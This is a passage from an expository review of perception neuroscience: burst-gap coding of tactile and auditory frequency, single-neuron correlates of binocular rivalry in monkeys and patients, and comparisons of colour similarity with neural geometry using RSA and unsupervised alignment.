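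The burst gap code is therefore an extreme case of a more general rule in which longer intervals count for more and very short ones hardly count. This rule also covers irregular trains, which have no burst rate. Vickery and colleagues describe an experiment with intervals from 4 to 113 milliseconds in which the felt frequency was about 80% of the mean rate. Other features of the train may matter too. *Mind the gap* (2026) reports that the shortest silence people with implanted nerve electrodes could detect was longer in slow trains than in fast ones, and that the wider spacing of the pulses explained only part of the difference.

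Vickery and colleagues suggest that the limit is near 15 milliseconds because ignoring shorter intervals would keep a single tap from feeling like several. Human touch fibres carry spikes at between 35 and 70 metres per second, so over the metre from fingertip to brainstem, the slowest spikes take about 29 milliseconds and the fastest about 14. The spikes from one tap therefore reach the brain spread over roughly 15 milliseconds. This spread closely matches the limit, but nobody has shown that it is why the limit exists.

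### Which fibres fire, and how many spikes

On the traditional account, Meissner fibres signal flutter and Pacinian fibres signal faster vibration. Smooth vibrations cannot test this properly, because a slow one strong enough to excite Pacinian fibres also excites Meissner fibres. Birznieks, McIntyre and colleagues instead used sharp taps of 3 micrometres, too small to excite Meissner fibres (*Tactile sensory channels over-ruled by frequency decoding system that utilizes spike pattern*, 2019). Twelve people compared the taps with smooth vibrations that mainly drove Meissner fibres. Taps at 20 Hz felt like a vibration of 22.0 Hz, and taps at 40 Hz like one of 43.6 Hz. Neither difference was statistically significant, and people distinguished frequencies about equally well through either type of fibre.

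Nagi, McIntyre and colleagues (2024), in *Contribution of remote Pacinian corpuscles to flutter-range frequency discrimination in humans*, numbed a small area of skin at the wrist and tapped on it. The taps still reached Pacinian corpuscles further away. The 12 participants no longer felt pressure at the spot, only a diffuse vibration, yet they could distinguish frequencies near 20 Hz at least as well as before.

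Adding spikes to a burst has little effect on the felt frequency of a vibration but makes it feel stronger. Ng, So and colleagues (2024), in *Multiplexing intensity and frequency sensations for artificial touch by modulating temporal features*, kept the gap between bursts at 36.5 milliseconds and put two to five pulses in each burst. The felt frequency averaged 24.9 Hz and showed no trend with the number of pulses. This average lies between the burst rate of 20 Hz and the gap code's prediction of 27 Hz, but is closer to the prediction. In a separate test, going from one pulse per burst to four made the sensation about 1.8 times as intense.

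In *Perceived tactile intensity at a fixed primary afferent spike rate varies*, Sharma, Ng and colleagues found that regrouping a fixed number of pulses changed the perceived intensity, so intensity does not depend on spike count alone. A single train can therefore convey both felt frequency and intensity, and describing it by its mean rate would lose the distinction between them.

### A similar rule for pitch

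In the main electrical experiment, every pattern repeated after 43.5 milliseconds, so a shorter gap always came with a longer burst, and people might have been responding to the burst's length rather than the gap. The results with pairs of pulses are evidence against this, because lengthening a short burst while the gap stayed fixed did not raise the felt frequency. An experiment on hearing tests this more strongly.

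Sharma, Ng and colleagues (2022), in *The burst gap is a peripheral temporal code for pitch perception*, played bursts of clicks to 13 listeners. Each click was a brief 5,000 Hz tone, chosen to excite the same fibres in the ear, so the listeners could not judge pitch from which fibres were active. The gap between bursts stayed at 16 milliseconds, which predicts a pitch of 62.5 Hz. The bursts lasted from 2 to 10 milliseconds, so the burst rate ranged from 39 to 56 Hz, and the mean click rate was always above 110 per second. Average pitch stayed within 7 Hz of the pitch predicted from the gap.

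The rule was less accurate for shorter gaps. With a gap of 6 milliseconds it predicts a pitch of 167 Hz, but listeners heard about 146 Hz when the bursts lasted 3 or 4 milliseconds. One of the 13 listeners seemed to follow the burst rate instead. When intervals of 4 and 6 milliseconds alternated, the train sounded like a regular one with an interval of 6.9 milliseconds. Earlier experiments by another group, with slightly different sounds, had given 5.7 milliseconds. Both values exceed the average interval of 5 milliseconds, which is independent evidence that longer intervals contribute more to pitch. Birznieks and Vickery co-authored the burst experiments in both touch and hearing, so a replication by another laboratory would be valuable.

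### From the nerve to the cortex

Touch nerves keep firing under anaesthesia, and the timing of their spikes still carries information about a vibration. Halawa, Dedek and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptation in somatosensory afferents improves rate and temporal coding*, recorded from touch fibres in anaesthetised rats while vibrating their paws. A decoder identified the strength of the vibration best from firing rates, and its frequency best from the intervals between spikes. The gap between bursts of spikes can therefore predict what frequency an awake person feels, but it can't predict whether a person feels the vibration at all.

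In the cortex, the roles of rate and timing are harder to separate. Harvey, Saal and colleagues (2013), in *Multiplexing Stimulus Information through Rate and Temporal Codes in Primate Somatosensory Cortex*, recorded 211 neurons in awake monkeys while vibrating their hands at 50 to 800 Hz. Firing rates rose with the strength of the vibration but, above about 100 Hz, hardly depended on its frequency. Many neurons were phase-locked, meaning that they tended to fire at a particular point in the vibration's cycle, though they could skip cycles. A few stayed phase-locked at 800 Hz, where a cycle lasts 1.25 milliseconds. Phase-locking occurred in 86% of neurons in area 3b (an early stage of touch processing in the cortex), 43% in area 1 and 3% in area 2.

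Harvey and colleagues tested whether this timing mattered for perception by asking people to rate how dissimilar two complex vibrations felt. The monkeys' firing rates accounted for 41% of the variance in the ratings, and adding the intervals between spikes raised this to 67%. The comparison assumes that the cortex works alike in monkeys and humans, and it does not show that the human brain uses the timing. Harvey and colleagues point out that better evidence would be a link between trial-to-trial changes in phase-locking and an animal's perception. Such a link would also meet the constant-stimulus check, which the burst experiments fail because their stimulus and spike train always changed together.

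Most of the burst experiments used flutter, where the firing rates of cortical neurons do vary with frequency. *Acoustic Flutter Processing in the Inferior Colliculus of Awake Marmosets* (2026) says that firing rate seems to matter more than regular timing for flutter in the touch cortex. *Texture is encoded in precise temporal spiking patterns in primate somatosensory cortex* (2022) explains that the dispute has lasted because the firing rates of cortical neurons respond to stimuli in much more varied ways than those of nerve fibres, so some rate code can fit almost any result.

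The nerve could carry frequency in the gaps between its spikes, and the brain could then convert it into firing rates. The two patterns with three pulses per burst could test this. If a cortical neuron fired faster for the pattern with the shorter gap, the brain would have converted at least some of the timing difference into a rate difference. According to Vickery and colleagues, nobody has yet found an easily interpretable code for vibration frequency in cortical neurons, or a mechanism that decodes it.

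### Stimulating the human cortex

Direct stimulation of the cortex can produce touch sensations without any spikes in the nerves of the hand. Hughes, Flesher and colleagues (2021), in *Perception of microstimulation frequency in human somatosensory cortex*, worked with two people who had spinal cord injuries and electrodes implanted in the touch cortex. The first participant's sensations depended on the electrode as well as the pulse rate. Some electrodes produced tapping at 20 pulses per second, and some of these produced buzzing or vibration at 100. Other electrodes produced hardly any sensation at 20. In both participants, raising the pulse rate made the sensation stronger on some electrodes and weaker on others.

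Stimulating a nerve gives more uniform results than stimulating the cortex. *Frequency Shapes the Quality of Tactile Percepts Evoked through Electrical Stimulation* (2022) found that pulse rate affected the quality of the sensation in much the same way at every electrode. This is probably because nerve bundles contain similar mixtures of touch fibres, whereas neighbouring patches of cortex contain different circuits. A rule linking pulse timing in the nerve to sensation may therefore not hold for the cortex.

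People can compare the frequencies of cortical stimulation, at least roughly. In *Functional Frequency Discrimination From Cortical Somatosensory Stimulation in Humans* (2019), three patients with epilepsy who had electrodes on the surface of the brain judged which of two stimuli had the higher frequency. The smallest difference they could detect was estimated at less than 10 Hz. But faster stimulation also felt more intense, so they may have been judging intensity instead.

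More recent work has tried to make the sensations feel natural. In *Biomimetic stimulation patterns drive natural artificial touch percepts using intracortical microstimulation* (2025), three people with spinal cord injuries compared cortical stimulation with a real press on a part of the hand that still had feeling. On 32% of electrodes, a pattern that varied the current to imitate natural activity felt more like the press than a simpler pattern. Comparing sensations directly avoids a problem raised in *Conveying tactile object characteristics through customized intracortical microstimulation* (2025), that people may use the same words for different experiences. *Intracortical Microstimulation in Brain–Computer Interfaces* (2026), a review, cautions that the stimulation does not fully recreate natural activity and that its settings can interact unpredictably.

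Stimulating the cortex with bursts that have the same mean rate but different gaps would test whether it follows the gap rule. Varying the rate of evenly spaced pulses can't test this, because their mean rate, burst rate and the reciprocal of the gap are all equal. If people felt a difference between the bursts when they were delivered to the nerve but not when they were delivered to the cortex, gaps would probably be converted to felt frequency before the signal reaches the stimulated cortical cells.

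## Binocular rivalry: neurons that follow what is seen

In the touch experiments, every change in what people felt came with a change in the stimulus. In vision, researchers can keep the stimulus fixed while the percept changes. In binocular rivalry, each eye views a different image, such as a face and a house, and the percept switches from one to the other every few seconds. Charles Wheatstone, who invented the stereoscope, described rivalry in 1838 after presenting a different letter to each eye (Logothetis, 1998, *Single units and conscious vision*). The time between switches varies at random. People can influence the alternation by attending to one image, but they can't keep seeing it indefinitely. Rivalry also occurs between afterimages, which stay fixed on the retina, so eye movements do not cause it.

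Flash suppression lets the experimenter control when perception switches. One eye views an image for a second or two, and then a different image appears in front of the other eye. The viewer sees only the new image for the next couple of seconds, although the old one is still there. But the new image also changes the input to the brain, so a change in firing after the flash is weaker evidence than a change during spontaneous alternation that the neuron follows what is seen.

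### Monkeys that reported what they saw

*Activity changes in early visual cortex reflect monkeys' percepts during binocular rivalry* (Leopold and Logothetis, 1996) reports recordings from two monkeys trained to press levers to show which of two striped patterns they saw. To check that the monkeys were not pressing at random during rivalry, the experimenters sometimes replaced the conflicting patterns with a single one, without warning. The monkeys reported these single patterns correctly more than 95% of the time. During rivalry, the durations of their reported percepts followed the same distribution as in humans.

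Only 6 of 33 neurons (18%) in V1 and V2, the first two cortical areas for vision, changed their firing with what the monkey reported seeing. In V4, further along the visual pathway, 26 of 68 (38%) did. Of those 26, 12 fired most when the monkey saw the pattern they normally responded to best, but 6 fired most when that pattern was suppressed, and the other 8 had no preference outside rivalry. In all the areas tested, most neurons kept responding to a pattern that the monkey no longer reported seeing.

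Behavioural experiments also suggest that the early visual cortex continues to process an unseen image. After someone stares at tilted lines, vertical lines appear to tilt the other way. Logothetis describes experiments in which this after-effect was just as strong when rivalry had hidden the tilted lines part of the time. Rivalry weakened after-effects that depend on more complex features, such as spiral motion, which suggests that suppression affects later stages of processing more.

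The inferotemporal cortex, near the end of the pathway for recognising objects, gave a very different result. Monkeys pulled one lever when they saw a sunburst pattern and another when they saw a different picture, such as an animal or a face. About 90% of the neurons fired according to which image the monkey reported seeing, and none fired only while its preferred image was suppressed. Researchers tested the areas with different images, so the percentages are not strictly comparable, but the increase is large. At the other end of the pathway, in the part of the thalamus that relays signals from the eyes to V1, researchers have not detected any neurons that follow the percept, according to *Enhanced perceptual selection of predicted stimulus orientations following statistical learning* (2023).

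According to *Tagged MEG measures binocular rivalry in a cortical network that predicts alternation rate* (2019), the functional MRI signal in V1, which tracks changes in blood oxygen, rises and falls with the percept, although most V1 neurons do not. Safavi, Kapoor and colleagues (2014), in *Is the frontal lobe involved in conscious perception?*, point to an experiment that measured the MRI signal and neuronal activity in the same monkeys and found that they diverged. A larger-scale signal can therefore follow the percept better than most neurons in the same place. That signal may partly reflect input from areas whose neurons do follow the percept, so this finding doesn't mean that the percept depends on it.

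### Inferring the percept from eye movements

Neurons that help a monkey choose and make its report would also appear to follow the percept. Instead of having the monkey report with a lever, researchers can infer what it sees from pupil size, which depends on the brightness of the image seen, or from the reflex by which the eyes follow a moving pattern. But pupil size also changes with arousal, and the reflex changes the input to visual neurons by keeping the seen image steady on the retina while the unseen one moves across it.

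Hesse and Tsao (2020), in *A new no-report paradigm*, put a small spot on each of the two images, in different positions. Someone who sees only the face also sees only the spot on it, and will look at that spot. The spots jumped to new positions every trial, so neither percept was tied to a fixed direction of gaze. They first tested the method on six people, who followed the spots while pressing buttons to report whether they saw, for example, Barack Obama's face or a taco. The percept inferred from eye movements matched the one reported by button on 93% of trials on average (range 86% to 98% across people).

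Hesse and Tsao then used the method with two monkeys that had never learned to report a percept. They recorded from ML and AM, two patches of inferotemporal cortex that respond strongly to faces. ML sends signals to AM, which is further along the pathway. They selected neurons that responded differently when the screen physically switched between a face and an object. The same difference appeared during rivalry in 200 of 348 neurons (57%) in ML and 153 of 210 (73%) in AM. The preference reversed in another 10% of the neurons in ML and 2% in AM. When the experimenters swapped the colours of the two images and the eyes that received them, most neurons continued to follow the face or the object rather than the colour or the eye.

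Recording many neurons at once made it possible to decode the percept on single trials. A linear decoder, which compares a weighted sum of firing rates with a threshold, distinguished face from object on 95% of trials when the images physically switched. In rivalry, it matched the inferred percept on 78% of trials. Both figures are averages over 12 sessions, and the best session reached 99% and 88%, respectively.

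Errors in inferring the percept explain only part of this drop. Suppose the decoder identifies the true percept 95% of the time and the eye movements are misleading on 7% of trials, as they were in people. The decoder would then agree with the eye movements on 0.95 × 0.93 + 0.05 × 0.07 of trials, or about 89%. If the eye movements were only as accurate as they were for the least predictable person, the two would still agree on 82%.

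The responses also differed between the two conditions. When the images physically switched, the average response of the face-selective neurons after an eye movement was usually either high or low. In rivalry, most responses fell between the two, even when Hesse and Tsao pooled all the trials, which removes any effect of mislabelling. They also considered whether the monkeys had seen mixtures of the two images. Their simulations matched the data only if half-and-half mixtures made up 50–70% of trials, whereas all the people tested reported seeing no mixture on most trials. The monkeys could have seen more mixtures than people do, but a simpler explanation is that the neurons were also responding to the unseen image.

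### Decoding the unseen image

Testing this explanation requires at least three images. With only a face and a taco, the seen image determines which one is hidden, so a decoder for one also decodes the other. Hesse and Tsao therefore paired image A with B in some blocks and with C in others. They selected the trials on which the monkey saw A and trained a decoder to identify whether the hidden image was B or C. It was right 74% of the time. When the monkey saw B or C and A was hidden, a decoder using the same neurons identified the seen image 88% of the time.

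The monkey may have been seeing B or C on some of the trials labelled A. If a decoder identified the image perfectly on those trials and guessed on the rest, its accuracy would reach 74% only if 48% of the labels were wrong. With 7% wrong, it would reach only 53.5%.

Among 66 neurons, those that distinguished B from C most strongly when the monkey saw them also tended to distinguish them when they were hidden (correlation 0.55), so the neurons did not divide into one group for seen images and another for unseen ones.

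A two-cell example shows how the same firing rates can carry both images. Suppose that each eye views either a face or a house, and that when both view faces or both view houses, the two pictures are different enough to rival. Let *s* be 1 if the seen image is a face and −1 if it is a house, and let *u* be the same for the unseen image. The firing rates, in spikes per second, are

r₁ = 20 + 8s + 2u, r₂ = 20 + 6s + 4u.

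Both cells fire more for faces than for houses, and both respond more to the seen image than to the unseen one. But the unseen image has a relatively larger effect on the second cell. Two weighted sums use this difference to separate the images:

2r₁ − r₂ = 20 + 10s, 4r₂ − 3r₁ = 20 + 10u.

| Seen | Unseen | r₁ | r₂ | 2r₁ − r₂ | 4r₂ − 3r₁ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Face | Face | 30 | 30 | 30 | 30 |
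| Face | House | 26 | 22 | 30 | 10 |
| House | Face | 14 | 18 | 10 | 30 |
| House | House | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |

The first sum is 30 whenever the person sees a face and 10 whenever they see a house, whatever the unseen image is. The second does the same for the unseen image. Real firing rates are noisy. If each rate varies independently with a standard deviation of 4 spikes per second, the first sum identifies the seen image on 87% of trials. The second identifies the unseen image on only 69%, because its larger weights amplify the noise more.

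### Neurons in the human lateral occipital cortex

Recordings from single neurons in people are rare, and most come from deep structures where surgeons place electrodes to locate epileptic seizures. For *Single-neuron correlates of visual consciousness in human lateral occipital complex*, Vanhoyland, Janssen and Theys (2025) recorded instead from the outer surface of the brain, in an area involved in recognising shapes and objects. They implanted five 96-electrode arrays in four patients with epilepsy and removed the arrays about two weeks later.

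Three of the patients, who had four of the arrays between them, took part in a flash suppression experiment with one picture of a face and one of a place. Of 36 neurons that responded more to the face, 23 (64%) followed the percept when the face came into view. When the place replaced the face, 11 of the 16 neurons suitable for this test (69%) followed the percept. The patients reported nothing during these trials, and in earlier tests they had seen no trace of the suppressed image. Yet 35 of the 36 neurons responded less strongly to the face when the place was still in front of the other eye than when the face replaced it in both eyes. This resembles the weaker responses in the monkeys' face patches. Vanhoyland and colleagues used only one pair of images, so they could not test whether the neurons distinguished one suppressed image from another.

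The stimulus was not quite constant across these trials. The new image always went to the patient's dominant eye, so the face was in one eye when the patient saw it and in the other when they did not. The image that had just appeared also differed.

Rivalry avoids the second problem. The patients pressed a button whenever their percept changed. One patient couldn't tell the two images apart in rivalry, which left four arrays. On three of them, a decoder began to indicate the new percept about 1.5 seconds before the button press. The experience also changes before the button press, and nobody knows by how much, because a patient may wait until the old image has disappeared completely and then needs time to decide and respond. The 1.5-second lead therefore doesn't establish whether activity in the area changes before the experience does. Earlier recordings from human frontal cortex had shown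 changes about 1 second before the report. Vanhoyland and colleagues warn against concluding from this difference that visual areas start the switch, because the patients and instructions differed between the studies.

They also tested backward masking, in which a picture appears for 16 milliseconds, followed by a patterned mask that often makes the picture invisible. On two arrays, pictures that the patients identified produced responses 15–45% stronger than pictures they missed. Decoders could sometimes identify a missed picture when the mask came late. The neural activity may have carried information about an unseen image, as in the monkeys, but Vanhoyland and colleagues think it more likely that the patients saw these pictures and misnamed them.

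Larger-scale activity in this area was more persistent than the firing of most neurons. While a single image was in view for one second, local field potential fluctuations between 60 and 120 Hz stayed strong at over 99% of recording sites, but only 7 of 37 face-selective neurons kept firing for the whole second. Decoders using spikes still distinguished the two images throughout on three of the four arrays, as did decoders using the field potential. Sustained experience therefore does not have to correspond to a larger-scale signal here, because a few neurons carried the information for just as long.

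### Prefrontal neurons and the problem of report

Neuroscientists disagree about whether prefrontal cortex, at the front of the brain, contributes to experience or only handles its consequences, such as decisions and reports. The answer bears on several theories of consciousness. In 2014, Frässle's group used functional MRI to compare rivalry with and without button presses. Much of the frontal activity disappeared when people did not have to report what they saw, and the group concluded that this activity reflected introspection and action.

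Safavi and colleagues objected that some frontal activity had remained. They also pointed to earlier recordings in monkeys, in which prefrontal neurons followed the percept during flash suppression even though the monkeys were not reporting what they saw. But they accepted that these neurons might only receive the result of a process elsewhere, for example in inferotemporal cortex.

*Decoding internally generated transitions of conscious contents in the prefrontal cortex without subjective reports* (Kapoor, Dwarakanath and colleagues, 2022) extended the recordings to spontaneous rivalry. Two monkeys viewed a pattern drifting upwards with one eye and a pattern drifting downwards with the other. The experimenters inferred the percept from the reflex that makes the eyes follow the motion. Of 364 units (single neurons, or small groups that could not be separated) that responded differently to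 the two directions outside rivalry, 76% fired more on average when the monkey saw the unit's preferred direction. The difference was statistically significant in 40%. Among the 46 units whose responses to the two directions differed most clearly, it was significant in 87%.

Within a recording session, a decoder identified the percept 86% of the time on average during rivalry, compared with 96% for physical switches. A decoder trained on one session and tested on another was right only 58% of the time, where chance was 50%. The electrodes may have picked up different neurons on different days, or the neurons may have changed their preferences. In either case, the link between population activity and the percept generalises, but a particular set of decoder weights does not, even within the same animal.

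Since the monkeys' eyes moved with the percept, the neurons might have been responding to the eye movements. Kapoor and colleagues therefore showed the monkeys single drifting patterns, sometimes letting their eyes follow the motion and sometimes making them hold their gaze still. A decoder trained in one condition worked in the other. For the first half-second, the neurons distinguished the directions of motion equally well in both conditions. After that, they distinguished them better when the eyes moved. The neurons therefore carry information about both motion and eye movements. The control did not include rivalry, so it does not show how much each contributed to the 86%.

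The recordings also suggest why functional MRI might miss this activity. Neurons that preferred upward motion were mixed with neurons that preferred downward motion across the array. When the percept switched, one group fired more and the other less, so the total could stay nearly the same. An MRI signal that averages over both groups could then be too similar to tell the percepts apart, even though individual neurons fire differently for each.

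Kapoor and colleagues argue that prefrontal neurons carry little information about the unseen pattern, because a decoder trained on physical switches also worked in rivalry. Their experiment is not a strong test of this, because a decoder can transfer perfectly as long as the seen image has the larger effect on firing. In the two-cell example, the unseen image also affects the first cell's firing rate, but without noise a threshold of 20 on that rate still identifies the seen image every time. Testing whether the unseen pattern is still decodable in prefrontal cortex would require an experiment with three patterns, like the one in the face patches.

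Even when a monkey has nothing to report, it may still think about what it is seeing, which the philosopher Ned Block calls the "bored monkey problem". Hesse and Tsao reply that their monkeys were busy following the jumping spots, although they accept that this only reduces the concern. Kapoor and colleagues' monkeys did not have to follow spots, but they had never learned to classify the directions of motion, so they had no trained response to prepare and then withhold. These precautions make motor reports an unlikely explanation for the prefrontal results, but they cannot rule out private attention or thought.

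Safavi and colleagues cite mixed evidence from patients with brain damage on whether perception needs prefrontal cortex to switch. Some patients with frontal damage have trouble switching between the two interpretations of an ambiguous figure, but one case study found normal rivalry after surgery had cut connections in both frontal lobes. Safavi and colleagues called for experiments that disturb prefrontal activity during rivalry while measuring the percept without requiring a report.

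### Synchronised firing near 40 Hz

Most of these studies count spikes and ignore their exact timing. Crick and Koch (1990), in *Towards a neurobiological theory of consciousness*, had proposed that awareness depends on this timing. They started from the binding problem. Different parts of the cortex respond to an object's colour, shape and motion, so something must mark which neurons are responding to the same object. They suggested that attention makes these neurons fire together in a rhythm of about 40 to 70 Hz, and that this synchrony places the object in short-term memory and makes the person aware of it.

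Synchrony can change while firing rates stay the same. If two neurons fire independently at 40 spikes per second, each spike of one has about an 8% chance of falling in the same 2-millisecond window as a spike of the other, which gives roughly three coincidences a second. If the neurons are perfectly synchronised, there are 40. A decoder that uses only average rates cannot distinguish the two cases.

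The best evidence came from the visual cortex of cats, where two neurons 7 millimetres apart had more strongly correlated rhythms when a single moving bar stimulated both than when two separate bars did. This supported a role for synchrony in grouping, but most of the cats were lightly anaesthetised, so the recordings provided little evidence about awareness. Crick and Koch suggested using binocular rivalry to study awareness directly.

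Logothetis argued from the rivalry recordings that synchrony could not be the neural correlate of perception by itself, since so many neurons changed their firing rates when the percept changed. This argument leaves room for synchrony to contribute alongside firing rate. In *A framework for consciousness*, Crick and Koch (2003) wrote that they no longer considered synchronised firing sufficient for a conscious percept. They thought that it probably helps one group of neurons win a competition with others, and that the winning group may not need it afterwards.

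Hesse and Tsao describe two ways in which the same neurons could carry both a seen and an unseen image. Both images might contribute to the firing rate, as in the two-cell example. Alternatively, some spikes might represent the percept and others the physical stimulus, distinguished by their synchrony with other neurons or their timing within a fast rhythm. Hesse and Tsao's data fit both accounts. If the second is right, sorting the spikes by timing should separate the two images better than firing rates can.

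### Which readout corresponds to experience?

A successful decoder shows that neural activity contains information about an image, but the person may not experience that image. A common further requirement is that the information be easy to extract. Crick and Koch call a representation explicit if a single layer of artificial neurons could read it. Such a layer could recognise a face from activity in inferotemporal cortex but not from activity in the retina, even though retinal activity contains all the information needed. They considered an explicit representation necessary but not sufficient for awareness of a feature. Evidence from the face patches supports the claim that it is not sufficient, because a linear decoder could read both the seen and the unseen image there.

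Preferring the more accurate decoder does not solve the problem, because accuracy depends on how many neurons the experimenter records. If the experimenter recorded 25 copies of the example's pair of cells, all with independent noise, averaging the second sum across the pairs would identify the unseen image on 99% of trials, but the person would still not see it. Models that predict the responses of visual cortex to new images have the same limitation, because predicting the firing rates well does not reveal which weighted sum of them matters.

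Researchers use reports or eye movements to label the trials, then choose the weights that decode the seen image. There is no basis in the two firing rates alone for choosing 2r₁ − r₂ over 4r₂ − 3r₁. Kapoor and colleagues avoided fitting the weights to the rivalry trials by training the decoder on ordinary viewing and testing it in rivalry. But in ordinary viewing the image and the experience of it occur together, so the decoder could still have learned to detect the image that drives the neurons most strongly.

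A better reason would be that the rest of the brain uses only one of the two weighted sums. Crick and Koch speculated that only a small set of neurons expresses conscious content, especially those that send signals from the back of the cortex to the front. If so, recordings should distinguish neurons by where they send their output, which the studies described here did not do. This is easiest in mice, but *Continuous flash suppression responses in mouse visual cortex* (2026) points out that nobody knows whether rodents experience rivalry.

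Changing the firing rates directly would be a stronger test. In the example, suppose a person sees one house while another is hidden, so both cells fire at 10 spikes per second. Adding 4 to the first cell's rate and 8 to the second's leaves 2r₁ − r₂ at 10 but raises 4r₂ − 3r₁ from 10 to 30. Adding 16 and 12 instead raises 2r₁ − r₂ to 30 and leaves 4r₂ − 3r₁ at 10. If experience depends on 2r₁ − r₂, only the second change should make the person see a face, even though both changes increase the firing of both face-preferring cells. To do this in a real brain, experimenters would need to control many neurons separately and have a way to find out what the person or animal saw.

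## Colour: comparing neural geometry with experienced similarity

The rivalry experiments link a single experience, such as seeing a face, to the firing of certain neurons. Another kind of link connects similarities between experiences to similarities between neural responses. Orange looks more like red than like blue, so if some brain area underlies the experience of colour, its response to orange should be closer to its response to red than to its response to blue. This kind of link yields many predictions, because 93 colours, for example, form 4,278 pairs. It also doesn't require neurons in different brains to correspond one to one.

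A perceptual space is a set of stimuli together with the similarities between them. *Geometrical structure of perceptual color space* lists examples for gloss, odours, vowels and the feel of textures. Colour is a convenient test case because a screen can show many colours while everything else stays the same.

### Comparing two tables of distances

In a typical experiment, people rate how different two colours look, for example from 0 (very similar) to 7 (very different). The ratings fill a dissimilarity matrix, a table whose entry Dᵢⱼ is the rated difference between colours *i* and *j*. Recordings provide a second matrix. Each colour evokes a population state *r*, and a common measure of the distance between two states is

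dᵢⱼ = 1 − corr(rᵢ, rⱼ).

The distance is 0 if the two colours evoke the same pattern of activity, 1 if the patterns are unrelated and 2 if they are opposite.

Representational similarity analysis (RSA) correlates the corresponding entries of two matrices. Suppose someone rates red and orange as 2 apart, red and blue as 6, and orange and blue as 7, and the neural distances are 0.1, 0.8 and 1.1. The correlation is 0.99. The difference in units doesn't matter as long as the distances rise and fall together.

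RSA needs labels because it assumes that "red" in one matrix corresponds to "red" in the other. This is a problem when comparing two people's experiences, since the same red light may look different to each. A high correlation can also hide a mismatch between individual items. Suppose one person rates two reds as 1 apart, two blues as 2 apart, and every red as 10 from every blue. A second person rates the reds as 2 apart and the blues as 1 apart, with the other distances unchanged. The two sets of ratings have a correlation of 0.99, but based on distances alone, the first person's reds match the second person's blues.

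### Matching without labels

Gromov–Wasserstein alignment looks for the best match between two structures using only the distances within each. It finds the table of weights Γ that minimises the total mismatch:

GWD = min Σ (Dᵢⱼ − D′ₖₗ)² Γᵢₖ Γⱼₗ, summed over *i*, *j*, *k* and *l*.

The weight Γᵢₖ is the extent to which item *i* in the first structure corresponds to item *k* in the second. With *n* items in each structure, the weights for each item add up to 1/*n*. The mismatch is small if the distances between items in one structure are close to the distances between the corresponding items in the other.

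The corners of a triangle with sides AB = 3, BC = 4 and CA = 5 can be paired one to one with those of a copy, with sides PQ = 3, QR = 4 and RP = 5, in six ways. Pairing A with P, B with Q and C with R gives a mismatch of zero. Pairing A with Q and B with P instead keeps the side of length 3 matched but swaps the other two, which raises the mismatch to 4/9. The other four pairings also give mismatches above zero, so the distances alone identify every corner. If the triangle is equilateral, all six pairings fit perfectly, so distances cannot show which corner is which. If only two sides are equal, two pairings fit perfectly, and they are mirror images of each other.

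For 93 colours there are about 10¹⁴⁴ one-to-one pairings, too many to check, so researchers start a search algorithm from many random tables of weights and keep the result with the smallest mismatch. They use the colour labels only afterwards, to calculate the matching rate, which is the percentage of colours whose largest weight falls on the same colour in the other structure.

Liao, Sawayama and Xiao (2024), in *Probing the link between vision and language in material perception*, used both methods to compare what people see with what they can put into words. Sixteen people arranged 72 images of soaps, rocks, squishy toys and blends of these by how similar their materials looked, and also described each image in writing. The correlation between the average arrangement and the average description was 0.74. Alignment without labels still revealed mismatches between individual images, especially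 the ambiguous blends. The descriptions captured broad categories of material better than finer visual differences.

### Colour judgements in typical and atypical vision

For *Is my "red" your "red"?*, Kawakita, Zeleznikow-Johnston and colleagues (2025) collected online ratings of 93 colours from 426 people with typical colour vision and 257 who were colour-blind, mostly with red–green deficiencies. Each person rated at most 162 pairs, too few to reconstruct an individual's colour structure. The researchers therefore pooled the ratings of 128 people at a time and aligned pairs of groups that shared no members. They did this for 20 random pairs of groups in each comparison.

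| Groups compared | Best match correct | Correct colour among best three | Correct colour among best five |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typical with typical | 51% | 83% | 94% |
| Colour-blind with colour-blind | 57% | 87% | 95% |
| Typical with colour-blind | 3.8% | 8.3% | 11.7% |
| Chance | 1.1% | 3.2% | 5.4% |

In the example Kawakita and colleagues describe in detail, the correlation between a typical and a colour-blind group was 0.66, which might be interpreted as substantial similarity in RSA. They think alignment failed because reds and greens are close together in the colour-blind structure but far apart in the typical one.

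Noise probably explains much of the shortfall from 100% within each kind of vision. Even if everyone had completed all 162 ratings, a group of 128 people would have provided fewer than five ratings per pair of colours. The analysis also provides little information about differences between individuals. Kawakita and colleagues estimate that aligning individuals reliably would take more than 4,000 ratings per person. Other methods need less data. In *Triadic comparisons reveal representational motifs in human color perception*, Zimnicki and Rogers asked people to compare 58 colours three at a time and fitted a separate three-dimensional space to each person's answers. The spaces predicted each person's judgements about items left out of the fit.

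People might rate crimson and scarlet as similar partly because they call both red. Studies of children can test this, because children's colour vocabulary is still changing. Kyoto University's *Do you see what I see?* (2025) describes work by Moriguchi's team, which found consistent colour structures across ages even though children's understanding and use of colour names changed considerably. This is evidence against a large effect of naming, although the team says studies need more colours and children from more varied cultures.

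### Colour geometry in the visual cortex

In human visual cortex, the area from which colours are easiest to decode is not the one whose geometry best matches perception. Brouwer and Heeger (2009), in *Decoding and reconstructing color from responses in human visual cortex*, measured functional MRI responses to different colours. They could decode the colours most accurately from V1, but similar colours evoked the most similar responses only in V4 and a neighbouring area, VO1. This is possible because an early visual area can respond differently to every colour without responding similarly to colours that look alike.

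Bohon, Hermann and colleagues (2016), in *Representation of Perceptual Color Space in Macaque Posterior Inferior Temporal Cortex*, analysed recordings from single neurons in two macaques that viewed 45 hues at each of three brightness levels. The neurons were in V4 and nearby cortex, where functional MRI had identified patches about a millimetre across that responded strongly to colour. The researchers compared 300 neurons in these patches with 181 neurons between them. They measured perceptual differences by the angle between hues in CIELUV, a standard colour space designed so that equal distances look roughly equally large to people. At the three brightness levels, the correlation between neural and perceptual differences between hues was 0.68 to 0.72 for neurons in the patches and 0.43 to 0.56 for those between them.

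These numbers do not establish that the colour patches are the better candidate for experienced colour, because Bohon and colleagues also simulated the cells in the thalamus that supply V1, and those scored 0.83 to 0.96. The simulated cells probably scored this high because of the shape of their responses. If each cell's firing varies as the cosine of the angle from its preferred hue, and the preferred hues are evenly spread, the neural distance between two hues separated by an angle θ is 1 − cos θ. For evenly spaced hues, this distance has a correlation of 0.99 with θ. Neurons in the colour patches respond to a narrower range of hues. Once two hues are too far apart to excite the same neurons, moving them further apart hardly changes the neural distance, so the correlation is lower. The simulated cells also had no noise, which probably raised their scores.

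A higher RSA score therefore doesn't always mean a closer match to experience. Experienced difference may also level off for very different colours, and the angle between hues would then be the wrong standard. Similarity ratings from the same animals or people would be better, though they would be hard to get from monkeys.

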